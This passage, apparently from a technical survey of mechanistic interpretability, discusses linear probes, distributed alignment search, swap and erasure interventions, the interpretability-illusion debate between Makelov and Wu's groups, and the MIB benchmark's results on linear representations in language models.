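| Rotation and uniform scaling | Cosines, perpendicularity, angles between subspaces |
| Rotation only | Lengths, distances, the size of an intervention |

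What a linear probe can read doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates, provided that training doesn't penalise large weights. The usual penalty makes the result depend on the coordinates, because the same readout may need large weights in one coordinate system and small ones in another. With a very strong penalty and two classes of equal size, the weights point almost along the difference between the class means.

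A claim that a concept is linearly readable depends much less on the choice of coordinates than a claim that two concepts are perpendicular. Yao and colleagues allow probe weights to be compared with displacements, but the researcher must first choose an inner product and defend the choice. To add the weights to activations, the researcher must also fix their scale. They give the example of a 2024 study by Bhalla and colleagues, which added both probe weights and displacements to activations and compared the two by cosine.

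Training leaves some angles undetermined inside attention heads, just as it does between word vectors. A head computes its attention weights from dot products between vectors called queries and keys. In the standard design, a change of coordinates for the queries can cancel one for the keys, leaving the network's output the same, so the angles between keys can't be properties of the function that the network computes. These changes don't affect the main activation vector that passes from layer to layer, so they don't rule out using cosines there.

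Yao and colleagues agree that the angles in a trained network are facts about that network, but say that a researcher who wants to generalise must show that the angles recur in other training runs. There is reason to doubt that they will, because *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020) proves that, for a large family of models, training determines the representations only up to a linear transformation. Linear probes could therefore read the same information from two such models even if every cosine differed between them.

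### Whether one direction persists

As we saw, a concept can be linearly separable in a vision model without having the same direction in every context. Across layers, it is harder even to define what "the same direction" means. Researchers often reuse a direction from one layer at another because both layers have the same number of dimensions, but Yao and colleagues point out that this assumes the coordinates mean the same thing in both. Comparing the directions requires an explicit map between the layers.

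Nabi tested whether the probe direction persists through training by comparing Qwen3-0.6B with a version that others had trained further on mathematics problems using GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. Probes fitted separately to each model distinguished reasoning from recall with an AUROC of 1.00. But the two models' probe weights had an average cosine similarity of only 0.445 across the 28 layers, and their differences between group means had an average of 0.453. Both similarities were highest in the early layers and fell to about 0.17 around the middle of the network.

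Some of this could come from how the directions were estimated. In the original model, the cosine between the probe weights and the difference between means averaged 0.85 and fell to about 0.73 near layer 15, although both directions separated the prompts almost perfectly. Training two probes on different halves of the data would show how much the weights vary when the model stays the same. A cosine of 0.45 is also much higher than the 0.03 or so typical of random directions in 1,024 dimensions, and the old direction might still separate the prompts in the new model.

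The low cosines are evidence against assuming that a direction stays fixed during training. DiRL makes this assumption when it computes a direction before training and uses it throughout. The low cosines could come from a change in how the model encodes this distinction in particular or from a change in the coordinates of the whole layer. To find out which, one could fit a linear map from the old activations to the new ones and check whether it maps the old displacement to the new one. But with 400 prompts and 1,024 dimensions, an invertible linear map can usually match the two sets of activations exactly, whatever they contain. The check would need many more prompts than dimensions, with some held out of the fit for testing.

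## Whether a successful intervention shows that the model uses the subspace

A probe can show that a concept is readable from a layer, but to test whether later layers rely on it, we have to change the activations and see how the output changes. Researchers do this by adding a vector for the concept, erasing the subspace that seems to hold it, or swapping the contents of that subspace between two inputs. Any of these interventions can change the output even if the network doesn't normally use the subspace.

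### Adding, erasing and swapping

Let v be a direction of length 1, and let P be a matrix whose columns are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span a subspace, so that PPᵀ projects onto it. With μ for the average activation vector, the three interventions are:

- Adding: h′ = h + λv
- Erasing: h′ = h − PPᵀ(h − μ)
- Swapping: h′ = h_base + PPᵀ(h_source − h_base)

Suppose a network for hierarchical equality stores Left along v, as 1 for "match" and −1 for "differ", and both are equally common. The interventions then change the stored value like this:

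| Intervention | If Left was −1 | If Left was 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Add 2v | 1 | 3 |
| Erase v | 0 | 0 |
| Swap v with a "match" source | 1 | 1 |
| Swap v with a "differ" source | −1 | −1 |

The algorithm predicts an answer for each of Left's two values, but not for 3 or 0. Only the swap always gives Left a value that it has on some input, so only the swap tests the equation that an alignment has to satisfy. An addition becomes a swap if we choose λ separately for each base, as the source's value minus the base's.

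Adding a vector tests whether later layers respond to a direction. Lee and colleagues give the example of a Golden Gate Bridge feature that Templeton and colleagues found in Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. Increasing the feature's activation made the model write about the bridge. But a response doesn't show what information the direction encodes on ordinary inputs. For example, adding the word vector for "yes" in the last layer will usually make "yes" more likely whatever the value of Left, even if the model stores nothing about Left along that vector.

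### Erasure and amnesic probing

Erasing a subspace tests whether the network needs the information in it. For a fair test, the erasure has to remove everything that a linear probe could read about the concept, and removing one probe's direction is often not enough. Iterative nullspace projection therefore trains a linear probe, removes the direction of its weights from the activations, trains a new probe on what is left, and continues until no probe does better than guessing. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, makes the smallest average change to the activations after which no linear probe can beat guessing. For a concept with two values, its formula is

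h′ = h − [w · (h − μ)]v.

Here v is the difference between the two group means, and w is the best probe's weight vector, scaled so that w · v = 1.

The earlier example with two neurons, h₁ = y + 3n + m and h₂ = n, shows the difference. The displacement for y is along (1, 0) and the best probe has weights (1, −3), so LEACE subtracts h₁ − 3h₂ from the first neuron. This leaves (3n, n), which keeps n and does not depend on y. Iterative projection first removes the direction (1, −3). What remains is proportional to 3h₁ + h₂ = 3y + 10n + 3m, and a second probe can still predict y from it with 61% accuracy. Removing that direction too leaves nothing, so n is lost along with y.

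In amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2020, researchers erase a concept and measure how much worse the model does its normal task. They compare the drop in performance with that from erasing equally many random directions, because removing any large enough part of an activation vector does damage. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports such a comparison for a model trained on sequences of brackets, and concludes that the model's predictions did not depend on distance information that a probe could read from its 64-dimensional activations. Removing the 2, 4 or 8 dimensions that the probe used had almost no effect on the model's accuracy, while removing random subspaces of the same size reduced it substantially. Even at 32 dimensions, half of the space, removing the probe's subspace did much less damage than removing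 a random one.

A loss of accuracy would have been harder to interpret. The erased directions may also carry other concepts, or the erasure may produce activations unlike any the network has processed before. The algorithm also doesn't define an output for when a variable has no value, so we couldn't check whether the model's errors matched it.

### How a swap can create its own effect

Swapping gives the variable a value from a real input, but the full vector may still be one that no input produces, because it combines the source's component in the subspace with the rest of the base vector. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such combinations can make a subspace appear to control the output when the network does not use it.

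Two coordinates are enough to see how. The first, c, is 1 or −1 depending on the concept, but nothing later in the network reads it. The second, d, would drive the output if it changed, but it is 0 on every input. Makelov and colleagues call directions like c causally disconnected and directions like d dormant. Now take the base (−1, 0) and the source (1, 0), and swap along v = (1, 1)/√2, which lies halfway between the two:

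h′ = (−1, 0) + v[v · (2, 0)] = (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1).

| What is swapped | Result | Value of d |
|---|---|---|
| c alone | (1, 0) | 0 |
| d alone | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| The whole vector | (1, 0) | 0 |
| The direction (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 1) | 1 |

The swap reads the concept from c and writes part of it into d. Exchanging the base and the source gives d = −1, so the output follows the source's concept even though the network had no connection between them.

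Gradient descent may converge on this direction because swapping along a direction at an angle φ to c changes d by 2 cos φ sin φ, or sin 2φ, which is largest at 45 degrees. Makelov and colleagues prove more generally that the strongest swap of this kind gives the two parts equal weight.

They argue that language models offer many opportunities for this in their MLPs, the blocks of neurons that alternate with attention heads. Each MLP in GPT-2 Small has 3,072 neurons, and a matrix then reduces their activations to 768 numbers. At least 2,304 dimensions of the activations therefore have no effect on anything later in the model. If the MLP's input contains a concept, some of those dimensions will probably vary with it, and they can serve as c.

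### Names and facts in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for the effect in indirect object identification, the task of naming which of two people receives something. Wang and colleagues had earlier traced how GPT-2 Small does this. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 (counting from 0) encode which of the two names came first, and heads in later layers use this information to pick the right name. The MLP in layer 8 contributes almost nothing.

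Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction for the order of the names in that MLP and another in the residual stream, the vector at each position to which every layer adds its output. They swapped the activations along each direction between sentences that differed only in the order of the names. Their main measure was the logit difference, the model's log-odds for the correct name over the other. A reduction of 100% means the swap removes the model's preference for the correct name on average, and a larger reduction means it reverses that preference.

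| What is swapped | Reduction in logit difference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| The DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream vector | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| The DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

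In the MLP, swapping one direction had a large effect on the log-odds, but swapping the whole activation, including that direction, had almost none. Most of the direction's effect also vanished when Makelov and colleagues removed its disconnected part, which cannot influence later layers. No direction in the residual stream is strictly disconnected, so there they removed the part that the three most important later heads could not read, and this made little difference. The residual stream direction also had a cosine of 0.78 with the direction to which those heads' attention was most sensitive.

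These results came from prompts with new names, places and sentence templates, so the MLP direction was not simply overfitted to its training examples. Subspaces of 100 dimensions produced only a slightly stronger illusion. When Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices, they found a direction with an even larger effect.

They also studied facts in GPT2-XL, a larger model. Given two prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", DAS could often find an MLP direction that made the model complete the first prompt with the second landmark's city. The effect again disappeared when the disconnected part of the direction was removed, and swapping the whole MLP activation did very little. This may explain why ROME, a method that changes a fact by making a small edit to an MLP's weights, worked even in layers that did not seem to store the fact, as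 Hase and colleagues had found. Makelov and colleagues show that ROME's edit is close to an intervention along one direction, which can create a route to the new answer in the same way.

### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, accept much of the mathematics but reject the word "illusion". In their view, these directions reflect how a network represents information, and a good interpretability method should find them. A network's activations usually vary in directions that later layers ignore, so a good direction may include some of that variation.

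Wu and colleagues show that the test can reject a good direction, using a small network from Makelov and colleagues' paper. Its three hidden neurons have activations (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second neuron plus the third, which equals x. The third neuron carries the signal, the first is disconnected from the output, and the second is dormant. When x is 1 in the base input and 5 in the source input, replacing the third neuron's base activation with its source activation gives an output of 5, as it should. When Wu and colleagues remove the part of this direction that has no effect on the output, the same intervention gives only 1.8, so the test would count the direction as an illusion.

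That figure depends on a detail. Wu and colleagues leave the remaining part of the direction at its shorter length, whereas a swap along the subspace it spans requires a vector of length 1. They say that restoring the length would make the apparent illusion worse, but working through the numbers gives the opposite result:

| Direction | Full swap | Remaining part, not rescaled | Remaining part, rescaled |
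|---|---|---|---|
| Third neuron | 5 | 1.8 | 5 |
| First and second neurons equally | 5 | 2.6 | 5 |

Both directions pass the test with rescaling and fail without it. The test therefore cannot separate the good direction from the spurious one in this network, though the example doesn't show that the test as Makelov and colleagues describe it rejects good directions. Makelov and colleagues note that the distinction is artificial here, because rotating the hidden layer makes the two directions exchange roles.

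Wu and colleagues' objections to the experiments are stronger. They say that an interchange accuracy of 4.2% in a model that solves over 90% of the problems is a failure to find any structure. The logit difference can also exaggerate a change. If a swap lowers the probability of the correct name from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by about half, but the model still gives the same answer. Makelov and colleagues anticipate this kind of objection. They argue that several components often contribute to one signal, so three components with effects of this size could together change the answer.

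The experiment on facts changed many answers, but it trained a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction only has to implement the algorithm "return the source's answer", which is easy to fit and explains nothing. The other experiment used new inputs for testing, but its accuracy was very low.

The two groups agree on the main measurements. Wu and colleagues repeated the search on indirect objects and reached an IIA of about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. They also traced where the information about the order of the names appears. At the final token, the IIA rose from about 11% before layer 8 to 48% in the output of that layer's attention heads and 69% after the whole layer. No single head in the layer gave an IIA above 0%, which suggests the information is spread across several heads.

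They still dispute how to describe a direction like (1, 1)/√2. We can rotate the two coordinates to p = (c + d)/√2 and q = (c − d)/√2. On every real input p equals q, and their effects on the output cancel because the output depends on d = (p − q)/√2. We can therefore describe the same network as having a disconnected direction and a dormant one, or as having two active pathways that cancel on real inputs. Under the second description, swapping p reveals a real pathway that q normally cancels. Makelov and colleagues consider this possible but implausible, because such perfectly balanced pairs would have to exist in nearly every MLP between two components that communicate. The result with random weights supports them, since a random MLP has not learned any pathways for the order of names. Under either description, an algorithm that assigns the concept to p does not describe what this component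 contributes on ordinary inputs.

Makelov and colleagues recommend swapping in the residual stream, since information at a given position cannot bypass it. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) follows this advice and, as another safeguard, chooses subspaces that depend on one another as little as possible. This would exclude the split into p and q, because each completely determines the other on real inputs.

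### Comparing the subspace with the whole vector

The residual stream doesn't remove the problem entirely. In the results above, the DAS direction there had a larger effect than the whole vector. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain when a part can exceed the whole. Let Δ be the change in the activation vector from base to source, and let w be the gradient of the output, which measures how the output responds to a small change in each coordinate. If we ignore curvature, swapping the whole vector changes the output by w · Δ, and swapping a direction v changes it by

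(w · v)(v · Δ).

For any set of perpendicular directions that span the space, these effects add up to the effect of the whole swap. Swapping along only some of the directions can therefore have a larger effect than the whole swap only if the remaining directions have a combined effect of the opposite sign. In the two-coordinate example, Δ is (2, 0) and w is (0, 1). The direction (1, 1)/√2 has an effect of 1 and the direction (1, −1)/√2 has an effect of −1, so the whole swap has an effect of 0.

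The same thing can happen in milder form when the network does use the concept. If w and Δ meet at an angle θ, the best single direction lies halfway between them, and its effect is larger than the whole effect by a factor of

½(1 + 1/cos θ).

At 60 degrees the factor is 1.5. For film reviews in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, Tanyel and Ayvaz measured the angle in the last activation vector before the output and predicted a maximum factor of 3.14. DAS reached 3.0. No later position or layer can add anything after this vector, so swapping all of it has exactly the same effect as replacing the whole input. Swapping only the part found by DAS had three times that effect, so it must do something that replacing the input does not.

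Tanyel and Ayvaz attribute most of the excess to the training objective. The usual cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the desired answer becomes more probable, even after the swap has matched the effect of a real change in input. When they trained DAS to match that effect instead, most of the excess disappeared. They tested this at the last vector in fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. In maps of six small models, ordinary DAS also had a larger effect than the whole-vector swap at most places inside the network, including some where the whole-vector swap had no significant effect. Much of that extra effect came from changes in where later heads attended. These effects were measured on test pairs, so they are better evidence of a widespread problem than the original MLP experiment.

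However, it isn't always suspicious when swapping a subspace has a larger effect than swapping the whole vector. Tanyel and Ayvaz study cases in which the desired answer is the source's own answer, but an algorithm with several variables can require a different one. If both pairs match in the base and both differ in the source, the answer for both inputs is "yes", so swapping the whole vector should change nothing, while swapping Left alone should change the answer to "no". For a test like this, we have to compare the swap's effect with the algorithm's prediction instead of using the whole-vector swap as a limit.

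### Random networks and control tasks

Makelov and colleagues' random MLP is one useful control, since a method that succeeds on it can create effects without any learned structure. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks for probes are another. CausalGym, a benchmark of 29 linguistic tasks that Arora and colleagues published in 2024, adapts them to interventions by replacing the correct next words with arbitrary ones. If the original task is to choose between "is" and "are", for example, a swap in the control task would have to make the model choose between two unrelated words depending on whether the subject is singular or plural. Predicting ordinary text doesn't require such a rule, so a method that succeeds must be creating much of the effect itself.

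CausalGym compares DAS with linear probes, differences between means and several unsupervised methods. It swaps activations along the direction each method finds and measures how far the log-odds move towards the source's next word. Arora and colleagues concluded that DAS consistently finds the features with the strongest causal effect. But Tanyel and Ayvaz report that its median score is two to three times that of swapping the whole vector, and in their reanalysis they attribute this lead to excess effect rather than a better choice of location. DAS is the only one of these methods trained directly on the effect of the intervention, so ranking the methods by the size of that effect favours it.

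### Checking that other concepts stay the same

A swap should also leave other variables unchanged. RAVEL reports two success rates, which Sun and colleagues call Cause and Iso. Cause is how often a swap changes the targeted attribute, and Iso is how often it leaves an untargeted attribute unchanged. A direction that made the model return facts about the source city, whatever the attribute, would get a high Cause score and a low Iso score.

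Canby and colleagues (2025) use two similar measures for interventions in general. Completeness is how thoroughly an intervention changes the representation of the targeted concept, and selectivity is how little it changes the representations of other concepts. (Hewitt and Liang use "selectivity" for a different measure, which applies to probes.) Completeness can expose the illusion in the two-coordinate example. The swap from (−1, 0) to (0, 1) moves c only halfway to the source's value, so a probe for the concept would no longer clearly indicate either value, even though the output changes as if the concept had changed completely.

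That swapped vector is also unlike anything the network normally produces, as it lies at a distance of 1.41 from both (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Grant and colleagues found that interventions can push activations outside their usual range and set off hidden pathways. But distance alone doesn't show that a swap is wrong, because a correct swap can also combine values that never occur together in real inputs, and an alignment also implies predictions about those combinations.

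### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, has a track for methods that locate an algorithm's variables in language models. Each submission consists of a map from activation vectors to features, its inverse, and a choice of features for each variable. The benchmark swaps those features between fixed pairs of inputs and usually scores the result by IIA. It uses only inputs that the model answers correctly.

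Its pairs are designed to separate variables that are easy to confuse. In the multiple-choice task, the algorithm first finds the position of the correct answer and then returns the letter at that position. Suppose the base's choices are labelled A to D, and the source's correct choice is the second, labelled Q. Swapping in the source's position should make the model answer B, whereas swapping in the source's letter should make it answer Q. A subspace that carries only the source's letter will therefore fail the test for position.

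For each layer, the researchers trained DAS to find a subspace. For neurons and sparse autoencoder features, they trained a mask that selects which ones to swap. The table gives scores for Llama-3.1 8B averaged over layers, with the best layer's score in brackets.

| Variable | DAS | Neurons | Sparse autoencoder | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the answer (objects' colours) | 77 (91) | 66 (73) | 58 (65) | 46 (68) |
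| Position of the answer (school science) | 74 (84) | 69 (82) | 55 (67) | 47 (72) |
| Continent of a city | 75 (83) | 68 (80) | 64 (72) | 53 (62) |
| Country of a city | 58 (64) | 53 (59) | 50 (57) | 47 (53) |
| Carried 1 in addition | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |

DAS did best on all five variables, which supports the view that directions are better units than individual neurons. But its lead over neurons was often small, and sparse autoencoders did worse than the neurons they were built from. DAS also had the advantage of learning new features from the algorithm, while the other methods could only select from existing ones.

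The city results show why the benchmark needs to test whether an intervention leaves other attributes unchanged. Half of the city prompts are about the targeted attribute and half are about another one. Swapping the whole vector tends to change every attribute, which is right for the first half and wrong for the second, so it scores close to 50.

No method found convincing evidence of a variable for the carried 1. In Gemma-2 2B, the scores were at chance, and neurons did slightly better than DAS, scoring 43 at their best layer against 35 for DAS. *MIB* suggests that these models may have no such variable, or that they may encode it non-linearly, perhaps as in onion representations.

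*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a later competition that used the same benchmark and improved some of these scores. One team entered this track, with two extensions of DAS. The first passes the features through a small neural network during training, and the second only through tanh, which squeezes each number to between −1 and 1. On Llama-3.1, the tanh version raised the average for continent from 75 to 84, for country from 58 to 70 and for language from 63 to 72. The neural network version did no better on these. The gains on multiple-choice questions were only a few points, and the tanh version scored 53 for the carried 1, about the same as ordinary DAS.

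Arad and colleagues warn that a non-linear method may learn the variable itself instead of finding it in the model, and they call for more controls. The large gains on cities are also not clear evidence of non-linear encoding, because the first method, as they describe it, uses its neural network only during training. If the final swap is linear, the method's higher scores mean that ordinary DAS had missed better linear subspaces.

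## Whether linearity can be tested before the alignment that relies on it

Distributed alignment search looks only for linear subspaces, so it is poorly suited to testing whether a variable has one. Sutter and colleagues point out that researchers would like to use alignments to find out how networks encode information, but the methods already assume a form for that encoding.

A high IIA shows that swapping some subspace has the predicted effect on the output, but this is limited evidence for linearity. The search covered only linear encodings, so a non-linear map might have fitted better. The variable may also lie on a curve inside the subspace, or the swap may have changed the output through a direction that is normally dormant.

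A low IIA is even harder to interpret, because the search depends on several assumptions. Suppose we are 80% confident in each of four assumptions: that the algorithm is right, that we are searching the right layer, that the block is large enough, and that the encoding is linear. If these are independent and the search succeeds only when all four hold, it will fail 59% of the time. A failure then raises the probability that the encoding is not linear from 20% to 34%. If we were instead 95% confident in each of the other three assumptions before the search, a failure would raise that probability from 20% to 64%. Testing as many of the assumptions as possible separately before the search therefore makes a failure easier to interpret.

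### A version of the hypothesis that can fail

Few researchers do this. Lee and colleagues counted two new papers that used the term "linear representation hypothesis" in 2022 and 447 in 2025. They also sorted a sample of the literature by how it uses the hypothesis. Nearly 40 papers assume it in order to justify linear tools such as probes, sparse autoencoders and steering vectors. Only 11 report supporting examples, and six report counterexamples. (Some papers appear in more than one group, and Sutter and colleagues' own paper is among those that assume it.)

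Lee and colleagues object that the evidence cited to justify a linear tool often comes from a different layer or concept. If the hypothesis is false in a particular case, the tool's results are still valid observations about that model. But the reason for choosing a linear tool no longer holds, and a non-linear one might have found more.

Their remedy is to stop asking whether the hypothesis is true in general. A claim should specify a model M, a location l in it, a feature f and a distribution D of inputs, together with a loss function ℓ, which measures the error of a prediction, and a tolerance ε. Write h(x) for the activation vector at l when the input is x, and f(x) for the feature's true value. The claim about formation is that there are a matrix W and a vector b for which

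E[ℓ(W h(x) + b, f(x))] ≤ ε, with x drawn from D.

This means that some linear probe has an average error of at most the tolerance ε. If the loss is 1 for a wrong classification and 0 for a right one, the average error is 1 minus the accuracy, so ε = 0.05 requires an accuracy of at least 95%.

The claim that the model uses the representation is relative to a specified intervention I on the activation vector h(x). It holds if replacing h(x) with I(h(x)) changes the output as the corresponding change in the feature should. Lee and colleagues note that the DAS swap and adding a concept's vector are both such interventions.

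In OthelloGPT, the best linear probe for "mine, yours or empty" had an error of 0.4%, so with a tolerance of 5% this feature passes the test for formation. "Black, white or empty" fails it, with an error of 25%. Under the definition, these are separate claims about different features, so the first result doesn't change the second. A researcher can still propose a new feature after a failure, but the original claim still counts as failed.

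The test for formation also avoids most of the assumptions that make a failed alignment search ambiguous. It doesn't require specifying an algorithm or a block size. With the usual training losses, gradient descent reliably finds the best linear probe, so a high error is seldom caused by a failed search. The probe still has to be trained on the right layer, but probing every layer takes little compute.

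### What the definition leaves open

The definition sets a tolerance for formation but not for use. In practice, an intervention will change the output correctly on only some inputs, so a researcher also needs a threshold for use, such as a minimum interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), and should choose it before running the experiment.

Passing both tests also doesn't guarantee that they concern the same thing. Yao and colleagues warn that two correct claims about different kinds of object, such as a probe's weights and a displacement, need not support each other. They find a similar mismatch in Arditi and colleagues' study of why language models refuse requests, which used one estimated vector in two ways. The vector's length affected the result when the researchers added it to activations, but not when they erased its direction from them. Both interventions worked, and Arditi and colleagues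 reported both as evidence for a single refusal direction, although the interventions rest on different assumptions about the space.

We can check the connection between a probe and a DAS subspace by applying the probe to the activations after the swap. If the probe now predicts the source's value, the swap has changed the quantity that passed the test for formation. If it still predicts the base's value even though the model's output has changed, the two tests depend on different parts of the activation vector.

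A more serious difficulty is that a variable can fail the test for formation and still suit DAS perfectly. Suppose the objects in an equality task are numbers, and a layer stores the difference d = x₁ − x₂ along one direction. The variable Left is "match" when d is 0 and "differ" otherwise. A linear probe applies a single threshold to d, but the pairs that differ lie on both sides of zero. If half the pairs match, and positive and negative differences are equally common, no threshold classifies more than 75% of pairs correctly.

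A swap does not have this problem. Take a base pair (1, 1), with d = 0, and a source pair (3, 1), with d = 2. If d is copied from the source, any later layer that checks whether d is zero will treat the base pair as unequal. DAS requires only that the variable have its own linear subspace, and here it has a one-dimensional one, even though no linear boundary separates its values.

In the formula Sutter and colleagues give for the equality network they trained, the first layer is a plain weighted sum of the inputs. If their code follows the formula, a linear probe for Left can't exceed 75% accuracy in that layer, yet linear maps find the algorithm most easily there. Lee and colleagues' definition requires a representation to pass the test for formation before it is tested for use, so applying the definition strictly may stop a researcher before a search that would succeed.

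A probe that matches the assumption behind DAS more closely would first project the activation vector onto a few directions and then apply any function to the result. This probe would be right every time on d. It needs the same controls as other non-linear probes, because the function could itself compute the concept from the variables that determine it.

### Identity, linear and non-linear maps compared

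Another way to avoid assuming linearity is to repeat the search with several families of alignment map. Sutter and colleagues suggest this and did it for the hierarchical equality task, comparing the identity map, orthogonal linear maps and RevNets. For the identity map, they chose each variable's neurons greedily, adding at each step the neuron that most improved the fit.

A higher score for the non-linear family means little by itself. When one family of maps contains another, its best score can't be lower. The pattern across layers is more useful. The identity map generally did worst. Linear maps found Left and Right in the early layers, but their IIA dropped sharply in the third and last hidden layer. With a ten-layer RevNet, the drop disappeared. (In the earlier networks of Geiger and colleagues, the linear scores had already collapsed in the second layer, so the place of the drop varies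 between studies.)

The gap at the third layer has at least three possible explanations. The network may store Left and Right there in a non-linear form. It may have already compared them and kept only the result. Or the RevNet may construct the variables from whatever traces remain.

The network's structure largely decides between these. According to the same formula, only a weighted sum and a softmax come after the third layer, so the answer depends on whether one number, the score for "yes" minus the score for "no", is positive. As with the circuit that stores D₁ and D₂, a linear swap of Left therefore can't give the right answer for every combination of the source's Left and the base's Right. If the four combinations are equally common, no linear map can score above 75%.

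So linear maps had to fail at this layer, regardless of how the network stores Left and Right. The RevNet's success also can't show that the network still uses these variables. The network can't compare two variables after the swap, so the RevNet must make the comparison itself when it converts the new coordinates back into activations. This argument assumes that the code follows the formula. If the code applies another non-linear function between the swap and the final weights, the network could make the comparison there, and all three explanations would be possible again.

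The distances that Sutter and colleagues measured between the nearest activation vectors, averaged over ten samples, also suggest that the network has finished with the variables:

| Nearest pair of inputs with | Layer 1 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|
| The same Left and Right | 0.0006 | 0.0003 |
| A different Left or Right | 0.011 | 0.015 |
| Different answers | 0.024 | 0.089 |

Between the first layer and the third, inputs with different answers move much further apart. The 0.015 in the middle row must therefore come mostly from inputs that differ in Left and Right but share an answer, such as an input where both pairs match and one where neither does. By the third layer, the network represents these inputs similarly, but they are still about 45 times as far apart as inputs with the same Left and Right, so a flexible map can use the remaining difference. The distances vary a lot between samples,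 and a small distance doesn't prove that a difference has no effect in the network.

Results from untrained networks are a further reason to distrust the RevNet at this layer. Sutter and colleagues report that, before training, alignments are easier to find in the later layers than in the earlier ones. These networks have learned nothing about equality, so the alignments must come from the maps.

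In the middle of a deeper network, later layers could make the comparison, so we would need experiments to distinguish the explanations. If the network has already used the variables, linearly swapping the answer alone should work, and scrambling everything else in the layer should have little effect on the output. If the network stores the variables non-linearly for later use, scrambling their traces while keeping the answer's subspace fixed should change the output. If the map constructs the variables, its score should be about as high on an untrained network, and should fall when we prevent it from mixing one variable's block with another's.

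### Linear maps and task accuracy during training

The most suggestive comparison comes from Sutter and colleagues, who repeated their search at successive training checkpoints of Pythia-410M, on the task of naming the person who receives something. The model began to learn this task only around step 3,000, but an eight-layer RevNet aligned the algorithm with the model almost perfectly at every checkpoint, including the one with random weights.

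A four-layer RevNet did nearly as well, apart from a dip at step 1,000. Sutter and colleagues suggest that the language model was then predicting words mainly from their overall frequency. RevNets with one or two layers reached perfect alignment only later in training. Linear maps came close to it only in the fully trained model, and their IIA rose roughly along with the model's accuracy.

Sutter and colleagues say they can't give a formal argument that the model learned the task by forming a linear encoding of the order of the names, though they find the conclusion intuitive.

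Part of the pattern would appear however the model encoded the variable. A linear map can compute little by itself, so its IIA should stay low until the model can produce the right name from the activations it receives. The low scores early in training therefore show that linear maps are weak, but they don't show how the model will later encode the variable.

The rise in linear IIA is better evidence of linearity. If the trained model had mixed the order of the names non-linearly with other information, its accuracy would have risen while the linear IIA stayed low. The rise doesn't show how simple the encoding is, however, because each swap replaced half of the layer's 1,024 dimensions.

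One could try to replace the intuition with a measurement, such as the size of the smallest map that reaches a given IIA at each checkpoint. This would capture how simpler maps succeed as training goes on. But it requires a way to rank maps by complexity, and in the task with three pairs of objects, which algorithm looked better depended on the maps allowed.

### A sequence of checks for one concept

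We can do only part of the testing before making any claim about the algorithm, because a swap needs a prediction about the output, which comes from an algorithm. But we can test a single variable with a small fragment of the algorithm, such as "if the order of the names changes, the answer changes to the other name". This requires us to assume much less than aligning every variable would.

The sequence below combines published tests and is not an established protocol. It starts from Lee and colleagues' requirement that the model, location, feature, inputs and tolerance be fixed in advance. The model has to be a particular checkpoint, since Nabi found that further training left a distinction perfectly readable but greatly changed its direction. The last column applies the checks to Sutter and colleagues' study of Pythia-410M, where the variable is the order of the names and the location is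 layer 12.

| Check | Result that would count against linearity | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| Read the variable from held-out inputs | A linear probe's error exceeds the tolerance in every suitable layer | Omitted |
| Compare non-linear maps | A non-linear map clearly beats all linear ones, including those that shear | RevNets tested, but no shears |
| Swap on unseen inputs | Linear swaps fail where non-linear ones still work | Tested with new names |
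| Repeat on a random network | None, but an equally high score makes the matching result on the trained network uninformative | Tested |
| Vary the number of dimensions | Linear swaps fail at every size | Omitted |
| Measure effects on other variables | Every linear swap that changes the variable also changes others | Omitted |

The study did not set a tolerance either. Without one, there is no agreed point at which an imperfect linear score becomes a failure.

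A linear probe would have been the easiest check to add. It should be trained to detect the order in sentences with one set of names and tested on sentences with another, so that it can't rely on memorised names. If it failed, the next step would be the probe that first projects onto a few directions, because the order might be stored like the difference d. Non-linear probes are worth running even when the linear one does fairly well. Lee and colleagues cite a 2021 study by White and colleagues, in which a non-linear probe recovered the grammatical structure of sentences in several languages more accurately than linear probes with the same number of parameters, so the improvement didn't come from a larger probe.

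In the Pythia study, the comparison of maps, the unseen names and the random network are informative only together. The RevNet's perfect score on the trained model is informative only because the RevNet failed on the random network when tested with new names. Linear maps did reasonably well on the same test, though not perfectly.

The remaining gap between the linear and non-linear maps is the study's only result that might count against linearity, and it has several possible causes. Part of the encoding may be non-linear. The order of the names may lie along a direction that is not perpendicular to the others, in which case a general linear map would close the gap but a rotation could not. Or the RevNet may be correcting the model's own mistakes, which we could check by testing only sentences that the model already answers correctly. If the gap remained with both a general linear map and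 this restriction, it would be evidence of a non-linear encoding.

The number of dimensions matters because the variable has only two values. If it lies along a direction perpendicular to everything else that varies, swapping one dimension should be enough, and larger blocks should add little. Sutter and colleagues used 512 dimensions throughout this experiment. They varied the block size in the equality network, where larger blocks gave RevNets higher scores, but didn't repeat this for Pythia. If the linear IIA were high at 512 dimensions and low at 16, the order of the names could still be encoded in a linear subspace, but calling that subspace a direction would be misleading.

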